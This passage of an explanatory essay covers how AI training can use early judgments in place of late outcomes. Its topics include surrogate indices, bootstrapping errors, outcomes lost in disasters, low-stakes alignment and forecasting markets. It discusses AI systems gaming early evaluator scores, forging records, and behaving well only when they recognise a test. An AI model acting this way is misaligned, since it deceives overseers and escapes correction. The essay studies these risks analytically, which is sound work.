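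For example, suppose 10,000 people see each design, 5% of them click, and 4% of those who click buy. Each design produces about 20 sales, so a direct estimate of its sales rate has a standard error of about 22% of the true rate. The two-step estimate uses 500 clicks for each design and 2,000 sales across all designs, which reduces the standard error to about 5%. Counting sales directly would take about 20 times as many visitors to be as precise.

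Cheikhi and Russo prove a general result for systems with a finite number of states, in which the future depends only on the current state. As the number of cases grows, the mean squared error of TD learning divided by that of waiting approaches

C(s) = the weighted average of C(s, s′) over the states s′ that follow s.

C(s, s′) is the share of visits to s′ that come after a visit to s, and C(s) gives more weight to states that add more uncertainty. If only 1% of checkout visitors come from a particular design, nearly all the evidence about the checkout stage comes from the other designs. If each design led to its own checkout page, C(s) would be 1 and TD learning would save nothing.

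TD learning's advantage can be much larger when comparing two starting points, which training must do to choose between actions. In simulations with 120 steps, TD learning reduced the mean squared error about fivefold for estimates of a single value and up to a hundredfold for estimates of the difference between two values. Once two cases reach the same state, the same estimate applies to both and cancels out. For instance, if two ways of draining a pump leave it in the same condition an hour later, an evaluator comparing them can ignore the next five years.

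However, the evaluator gets this saving only by forgetting something. If the record of each checkout visitor includes the design they came from, no two designs lead to the same state. The martingale argument assumed an evaluator who never forgets, but no two pumps have exactly the same history, so an evaluator who treated every history as different could never combine evidence from separate pumps. But forgetting can also cause errors. In a case Sutton describes, the bad game position always leads to a win if the new position came before it, so a player who judges the bad position without remembering how it arose will undervalue the new one. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a program should learn what it can safely forget.

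### What the early evidence must capture

The estimate of 37 pumps has a similar hidden assumption, that 81.8% of pumps with a "good" report are sound whichever method the AI used. This would be true if the inspector measured something that determines how long a pump lasts, such as how well the seal sits, and the method affected the pump's lifespan only by changing that.

But suppose the inspector passes 90% of sound pumps and 30% of unsound ones, whatever the method. If 80% of a new method's pumps are sound, they will average only 0.677 on the old six-month scores. Developers could calculate the true share of sound pumps from the pass rate, but this magnifies the random variation. If 60% of a method's pumps are sound, they would need about 250 pumps instead of 96. The early evidence would still arrive sooner, but it would require 2.6 times as many cases as the later evidence instead of 2.6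 times fewer.

An early measurement used in place of a late outcome is called a surrogate. Cancer researchers, for example, may use tumour size in place of survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates. They start with an experiment that records the treatment and the early measurements but ends before the outcome. They add older records that contain the early measurements and the outcome but not the treatment. From the older records, they estimate the surrogate index,

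index(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ],

where Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is whatever was known before treatment. In a randomised experiment, the estimated effect is the average index with the treatment minus the average index without it. This equals the true long-term effect under three conditions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** among cases with the same X, nothing that affects the results also affects who gets the treatment. Random assignment guarantees this.
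- **Surrogacy:** for cases with the same S and X, knowing the treatment doesn't help to predict Y. The early measurements must therefore carry every path from the action to the outcome.
- **Comparability:** cases with the same S and X have the same distribution of outcomes in the older records as in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues prove that the data can't test surrogacy, because neither dataset contains the treatment, the early measurements and the outcome together. Surrogacy would fail if, for example, smaller classes raised pupils' later earnings by improving social skills that their test scores don't measure.

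Training an AI makes surrogacy and comparability harder to satisfy, because training searches for actions that aren't in the records. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. But a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in buying. Also measuring their time on the website would reduce the error in predicting purchases, though it might not remove it.

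Surrogacy can fail even if an action affects the later outcome only through the early measurements. Suppose pumps at plants with careful staff get better six-month reports and also last longer because of later maintenance. Estimates based on the records would then overstate how much a better report adds to a pump's life, and therefore overstate the benefit of a repair method that improves reports. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses this problem, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a method for estimating long-term effects when hidden causes like staff care are present.

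In the worst case, an action improves the surrogate but harms the outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose a heavy grease makes pumps run quietly at six months but slowly damages their seals. The share of "good" reports rises from 66% to 90%, so the average six-month score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 × 0.818 + 0.1 × 0.176 = 0.754. But if only 58% of the greased pumps with "good" reports are sound, and only 17.6% of the other greased pumps are, the true average falls to 0.54. Training on six-month scores would teach the AI to use the grease, even though nobody has hidden or misreported anything.

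Surrogates have worked well in some cases where researchers could check them. Athey and colleagues studied a California job training programme with nine years of employment records. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from early results there and records from three other sites. Using six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller, equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many participants.

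They could tell that six quarters were enough only because the nine-year results were already available. They therefore suggest building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) shows why the choice of date matters. It tested a surrogate index on an eight-week subscription discount. Estimates based on more than one month of data were indistinguishable from the true long-term effect, but the one-month estimate differed from the later ones. After one month the discount was still running, so no subscriber had yet reacted to the price going back up.

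### How a bad judgment spreads

If a later score is too high, training passes the error back to every score before it. Small errors can also add up. Suppose the evaluator scores a repaired pump every month for five years, and each score is 0.005 higher than the next one on average. Hardly anyone would notice the monthly error, but the score from the day of the repair would be 60 × 0.005 = 0.3 too high.

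Whether repeated training corrects an error depends on where the error comes from. Suppose developers repair a new batch of pumps every six months and use the previous batch's average six-month score as the starting score for the next. The evaluator uses this starting score to interpret the next reports. The table shows what happens to two mistakes from earlier examples. In the patch example, the evaluator knows the inspector's pass rates but starts from 70% when the true share of sound repairs is 45%. In the painted-pump example, the evaluator starts from the correct 60% but doesn't know that the inspector passes every pump.

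| Batch | Starting score, patches (45% sound) | Starting score, painted pumps (60% sound) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| Second | 0.606 | 0.818 |
| Third | 0.546 | 0.931 |
| Fourth | 0.509 | 0.976 |

The score for patches approaches the truth because the reports still contain real evidence. The score for painted pumps approaches 1 because each round builds on the previous round's mistake as if it were knowledge and counts the same worthless report again. Ten batches would pass before the first five-year outcome revealed the error.

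Using earlier judgments in place of later ones lets an AI benefit from influence sooner. If developers reward it only for five-year outcomes, painting an unsound pump gains it nothing, because the pump still fails. If they reward it according to the six-month score, the paint increases its reward at six months. Once the day-of-repair score has been trained to predict good reports for painted pumps, the paint increases its reward immediately. A longer chain of judgments also gives the AI more opportunities for influence, because with λ = 0 it can raise every earlier score by swaying a single later one.

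A higher λ reduces the effect of errors in the early score. If the six-month score is 0.1 too high, a target with λ = 0.5 is only 0.05 too high. But half of that target's weight is on the five-year outcome, so developers can't finish calculating it until they know that outcome.

MONA also uses a judgment in place of later rewards, but its overseer makes that judgment without seeing what the action led to. In bootstrapping, the evaluator makes the next judgment after seeing the first results, so the AI again has a reason to influence them.

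### Systems that learn before the outcome

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) reports that many technology companies invest in estimating long-term effects from short-term data, often using the framework of Athey and colleagues.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recommends podcasts on Spotify. The system aims to find shows that people keep listening to, measured by the number of days a listener returns to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. This measure isn't available for a new show until 60 days after its first listeners discover it, when the show is no longer new.

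The system therefore uses complete records of older shows to learn how each day's listening relates to later listening. For a new show, it combines what it has learned with the days observed so far, and revises its estimate as more data arrive. It also tracks how uncertain the estimate is. In tests on shows it hadn't seen, its predictions were fairly accurate after only ten days.

Zhang and colleagues used recorded listening data to simulate four ways of choosing among 200 shows. One method judged each show by whether listeners came back the next day, and it kept choosing worse shows than it could have, however long it ran. Another waited for full 60-day results and did about as badly until those results began to arrive. A third used partial records and did only slightly worse than an imaginary method that had all 60 days of results immediately.

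The method's success depended on the older records. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the system had learned from them with uninformative starting beliefs, it did no better than waiting. In another simulation, they replaced one of the 60 available shows every day. Most results then arrived too late to be useful, so waiting did no better than using the next-day measure. The method that used partial records lost less than half as much as either. After a two-month trial involving hundreds of millions of users, Spotify adopted the approach for its podcast recommendations.

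This case is easier than judging a repair from an inspection. The first 10 days of listening are part of the 60-day total, so they measure some of the outcome directly. The system also has millions of completed records and gets new ones every day. But those records show only whether people kept listening, not whether they were glad they had. A show that becomes a habit its listeners regret could score well on both day 10 and day 60.

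Language-model training uses bootstrapping over much shorter periods. PPO, one of the algorithms in the shopping experiments, usually trains an additional network to predict the final reward from a partly written response. It combines the changes in these predictions using a parameter, λ, so that each part gets credit before the noise from later parts is added. GRPO compares complete attempts instead of using this network.

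The search agents that Tao and colleagues trained also earned credit from changes in an estimate. A frozen copy of the original model made that estimate, so training couldn't make its errors worse from one round to the next.

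## What if the outcome never becomes known?

When some outcomes never reach the evaluator, scores based only on the rest can favour the most dangerous actions, and waiting longer may not help. A catastrophe may destroy the evaluator or the records, a harm may be too small for anyone to notice, or nobody may ask the people harmed. Developers can limit the problem by making cautious assumptions about missing cases and by testing for catastrophes in advance. They can also pay forecasters to predict each other's answers, but the forecasters may all make the same mistake.

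### When failure destroys the record

Suppose 600 of 1,000 pump repairs are sound, and 200 of the 400 unsound ones cause fires that destroy the pumps and their records. The evaluator learns the outcomes of only 800 repairs, of which 600 are sound, so the average score is 0.75 instead of 0.6.

A more dangerous method can score even higher. If half of a method's repairs are sound and every failure causes a fire that destroys the record of that repair, all the recorded outcomes are successes and the average is 1.0. A method that is sound 90% of the time and never causes a fire averages 0.9. Training therefore favours the first method, even though it causes a fire half the time.

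Collecting more cases doesn't correct this. Let s be the true share of sound repairs, and suppose records survive for a share g of the sound ones and a share b of the unsound ones. As the number of cases grows, the average over recorded cases approaches

s·g / (s·g + (1 − s)·b).

With s = 0.6, g = 1 and b = 0.5, the formula gives 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, however many cases developers collect. If records disappear at random, g equals b and the formula gives s, so developers lose precision but the average is still right.

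More time can make the error worse. Suppose each unsound repair has a 13% chance per year of causing a fire. Among the surviving records, the share of sound repairs rises from 0.6 to 0.63 after one year and 0.75 after five, even though no pump has improved.

An evaluator who knows about the fires can avoid this mistake by treating a missing record as evidence of failure. The 200 repairs without records then score 0, and the overall average is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. But if the failure is a catastrophe that kills the evaluator or ends the training, the AI never receives the low score that would have corrected it.

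### Harms too small to notice

Suppose an AI's health advice raises each user's yearly risk of an illness from 1% to 1.1%. Among 10 million users, this causes 10,000 extra cases a year, for a total of 110,000. The chance that the advice caused any given user's illness is only one in eleven, so users who fall ill have little reason to give it a low score.

Developers could compare users with similar people who don't use the AI. To detect the difference reliably, they would need about

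n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For risks of 1% and 1.1%, n is about 163,000. If the advice raised the risk by half as much, n would be about 640,000.

Waiting does help in this case, because nothing hides the extra illnesses. Over five years the risks grow to about 4.9% and 5.4%, and 33,000 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. But the comparison group would have to avoid the AI's advice for five years, which may be impossible if everyone's doctor uses it. Developers would also learn about only one kind of advice, and they would need to know which illness to look for.

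### People who never give a score

An evaluator can also know everything an action did to them and still miss most of its effects. Suppose an AI stops a pump from leaking by diverting waste into a stream. The pump's owner gains 1, and ten households downstream each lose 0.2, so the true value is −1. If developers ask only the owner, the score is 1, and it will still be 1 if they ask the owner again in five years.

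Developers can survey a random sample of the people who don't use the AI but live with its effects, or appoint somebody to represent them. They can't survey people who haven't been born, so somebody alive now has to predict how the action will affect those people and what standard they would judge it by. The evaluator is then relying on foresight again. Better records don't solve this, because the missing information is the judgment of future people.

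### Assuming the worst

Developers who don't know why cases are missing can still calculate limits on the true average. In the first pump example, 80% of the repairs have a score, and those scores average 0.75. If all the missing repairs were unsound, the true average would be 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If they were all sound, it would be 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The true average must lie between these limits, however many of the failures caused fires.

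The table compares this range with two single scores, one that ignores missing cases and one that counts them as failures. The last row describes a good method used at remote plants that lose 30% of their records at random.

| Repair method | True share sound | Average of recorded cases | Possible range | Missing cases scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of failures burn the records | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 |
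| Every failure burns the records | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.50 |
| No records lost | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Records lost at random | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 0.93 | 0.63 |

The range is valid but often too wide to decide between options. For instance, it can't show that the method with no lost records is better than the one that burns the records of every failure. Tracking down missing cases narrows the range, but collecting more ordinary cases doesn't. If developers picked 50 of the 200 missing pumps in the first example at random and found that all 50 were unsound, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the missing pumps were sound. The upper limit would then fall from 0.80 to 0.61.

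A training program needs a single number. Scoring every missing case 0 is the cautious choice, and it also removes the reward for losing records. If developers instead gave missing cases the usual average of 0.6, an unsound repair would earn 0.6 without a record and 0 with one.

The last row of the table shows the drawback. The method used at remote plants scores 0.63, so a method that is sound only 70% of the time would score higher at plants that keep good records. An AI trained this way may avoid useful work that is hard to document, and it also has a reason to forge records.

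Giving every missing case the worst possible score does more harm when the worst outcome is much worse than a failed repair. Suppose a sound repair is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −100, and developers score every missing case as −100. If clerks lose 1% of files by accident, even an AI whose repairs are always sound averages 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. It would score higher by repairing nothing, which earns 0.

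### When later correction is enough

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano distinguishes between situations where developers can learn from an AI's mistakes and those where one mistake could be disastrous. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This definition excludes situations where an AI could quickly corrupt its own training or take control away from people.

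To make this precise, let ρ be the most that one decision can matter if all later decisions are good ones. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can use new data to correct the AI. Over T decisions, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that always does what people want, within a constant multiple of

ρ · k · √T.

The loss per decision then shrinks as T grows, so a hundred times as many decisions would reduce it to a tenth.

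Christiano describes ρ·k as the total damage AI systems can do before retraining. Waiting for hindsight increases this total. If an AI repairs one pump a day and each repair can do at most 1 unit of damage, it can do up to 1,825 units before the first five-year score arrives, compared with about 180 before the first six-month score.

The argument for relying on later correction is that developers can train the AI on decisions it actually faces, without having to anticipate every difficult one. When circumstances change, the AI may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large. The mathematical guarantee covers a class of learning problems that doesn't include neural networks, though Christiano expects a similar guarantee to hold for them.

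However, the argument assumes a good training objective, and missing outcomes can make the objective bad. Each time developers retrain on the surviving records, they get 0.75 again. The health advice is low-stakes for any one user, but correction can't begin until somebody detects the harm. Christiano acknowledges that a low-stakes world could still "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". A reader commenting on the essay thinks existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, but this claim is hard to check for harms that nobody can see.

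For catastrophes, developers need evidence before they deploy the AI. Christiano mentions adversarial training, in which developers search for situations where the AI would behave disastrously and train it not to. He also mentions verification, in which they try to prove that it won't. A fire in a simulated plant doesn't harm the evaluator or destroy the records, so the evaluator can give the failure a low score as usual.

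Testing random situations isn't enough when failures are rare. Developers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million. An AI with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster at each decision would still cause one every 100 days on average if it made 10,000 decisions a day. Developers therefore have to look for dangerous situations deliberately, but an AI that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Christiano expects methods for finding out what an AI knows to help with this, because a treacherous AI in some sense knows about the problem.

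### Forecasters who predict each other

Some questions have no observable answer, such as how many people would have died in a pandemic if the government had chosen a different policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday 11/15*).

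But forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once all three have settled on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing. The careful answer is the only stable one if the others know that Anna always works hard, and if everyone believes that careful work leads to the same answer.

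Forecasters may also misreport their beliefs because they expect the other group to be biased, or they may secretly coordinate with a friend in it. A forecaster with private information, such as an untranslated article, gains by ignoring it unless the other group is likely to know about it too. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it. Large groups won't help when the information is a reading that only the AI's own sensor recorded.

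Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose outcomes would become known. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. Another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. A control group knew that a random draw would decide its prizes. The table shows errors relative to the control group's average, with lower numbers meaning smaller errors.

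| What decided the prizes | Error of the central forecast (median) | Error across the full range of forecasts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Match with the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting reality for central forecasts (p = 0.40) and slightly worse across the full range (p = 0.03). Both groups beat the control group. But the superforecasters in the study were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so if the group predicting the panel had to match their forecasts, the truth still indirectly influenced that group's scores. The experiment therefore gives limited evidence about questions where nobody's reward depends on the truth.

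In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams couldn't communicate, but they ranked the effects for 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Some later research supported their low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The forecasters considered stay-at-home orders the most effective single policy. Several studies found only weak evidence for these orders, although the versions of the policy differed.

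Agreement didn't guarantee accuracy. In August 2020, the forecasters' median prediction for total deaths that year was 280,000, but the reported number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the difference was usually small.

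*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival, where feedback is slow and there are few good early signs of long-run outcomes. This would give forecasters a reason to work on such questions, but it couldn't show whether their answers were right.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that pays forecasters according to a later forecast instead of an outcome. People give their probabilities one at a time, after seeing all the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of ending. The last k people receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, treating the final forecast as the truth.

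If q is someone's forecast, q′ the one before it and r the final one, the payment is

r · log(q/q′) + (1 − r) · log((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).

Suppose the forecast probability that a pump is sound starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.8. Someone who moved it from 0.6 to 0.75 earns 0.085, and someone who moved it from 0.6 to 0.5 loses 0.101.

This design relies on the martingale property, which means that if a forecaster reports honestly and later forecasters use the report correctly, the forecaster expects the final forecast, on average, to equal their current belief. But lying may still bring a higher reward. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a forecaster whose evidence supports 0.49 but who could pretend to have evidence for 0.99. If the only later forecaster has almost no other information, they will believe the lie and also forecast about 0.99. If the starting forecast was 0.5, the reward is then almost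 zero for honesty and about 0.64 for lying.

The remedy is to ensure that enough independent evidence arrives later to outweigh a lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the influence of a false report shrinks exponentially with the number of later forecasters. With evidence as good as the original pump inspector's, 23 later reports are enough, by their formula, to keep the expected final forecast within 0.01 of the forecaster's honest belief.

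The proof assumes that everyone is rational, cares only about average payment, and starts from the same beliefs about how the evidence arises. Each person's evidence must be independent of the others' once the truth is fixed, and must be at least slightly informative without being conclusive. Different pieces of evidence must also lead to different forecasts. Painted pumps break the independence assumption, because the same paint fools every inspector. The market's forecast could then approach certainty that a pump is sound, and everyone who moved it in that direction would earn a reward.

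Forecasters could also all repeat the same number. Nobody would then improve on the previous forecast, so these payments would all be zero, less than forecasters could expect to earn by forecasting honestly. That makes the strategy unattractive but doesn't rule it out.

Srinivasan and colleagues offer a theory and call for experiments to test it, noting that the few experiments with related methods have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the real outcomes. This result is therefore no evidence that traders would be as accurate if they knew from the start that their payments would depend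 only on later prices.

### Payments that can't fall below zero

Retroactive funding applies hindsight to charity. Investors pay for a project, and a foundation buys their shares if the project turns out well. The main attraction is that the foundation doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed.

The main objection is that investors lose no more from a disaster than from a harmless failure. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* gives the example of a $1 million project that would cure malaria in Senegal, a benefit worth $5 million, but has a 25% chance of causing cancers that cost $100 million. On average, the project does $20 million of net harm. Investors still fund it because they receive $5 million if it goes well and nothing if it doesn't, for an expected return of 0.75 × $5 million = $3.75 million on their $1 million.

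*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* argues that this is hard to prevent. A project's price depends on the most generous future buyer, so one careless foundation can make a bad gamble profitable even if all the others refuse to pay. Letting investors bet against the project doesn't solve this, because harmful projects can get funded even when investors predict future payments perfectly. If shares have a 10% chance of being worth $1 million and are otherwise worthless, $100,000 is a fair price, and anyone who bets on a lower one loses money on average.

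Supporters and commenters have proposed several remedies:

- Foundations could pay no more than the project seemed worth before anyone knew the result. The malaria project would then earn nothing. But foundations would have to judge the original risks, and hindsight bias could make a lucky gamble look sensible. Astral Codex Ten suggests that spotting a possible disaster may still be easier than predicting success.
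- Investors could deposit money that they lose if the project does harm. For the malaria project, the deposit would have to exceed $11 million to remove the expected profit of $2.75 million. Somebody would have to set this amount in advance, and large deposits would also discourage good but risky projects.
- Investors could buy insurance that pays for any harm. A fair premium for the malaria project would be $25 million, so nobody would fund it. This leaves the prediction to insurers, but they must be able to pay, and somebody must survive to assess the damage.

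Other commenters reply that ordinary companies already work this way. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and most countries accept this because it encourages new businesses. Critics answer that a harmful company usually stops growing and its victims can sue, whereas a single charitable project could do lasting damage before anyone evaluates it. The team running one such market points out that prize contests have long had the same weakness without routinely causing catastrophes, and says it can remove risky projects from its site. A commenter on the post *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* is interested in these markets but expects current designs to make AI risk worse, because they would reward progress in AI well before its harms appeared.

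AI developers can penalize a disaster by giving it a score of −100, without needing deposits or insurance. The malaria gamble would then average about −20, and training would discourage it. But this works only if the disaster gets scored. If the disaster destroys the records and developers leave out cases with missing records, the same gamble averages 5.
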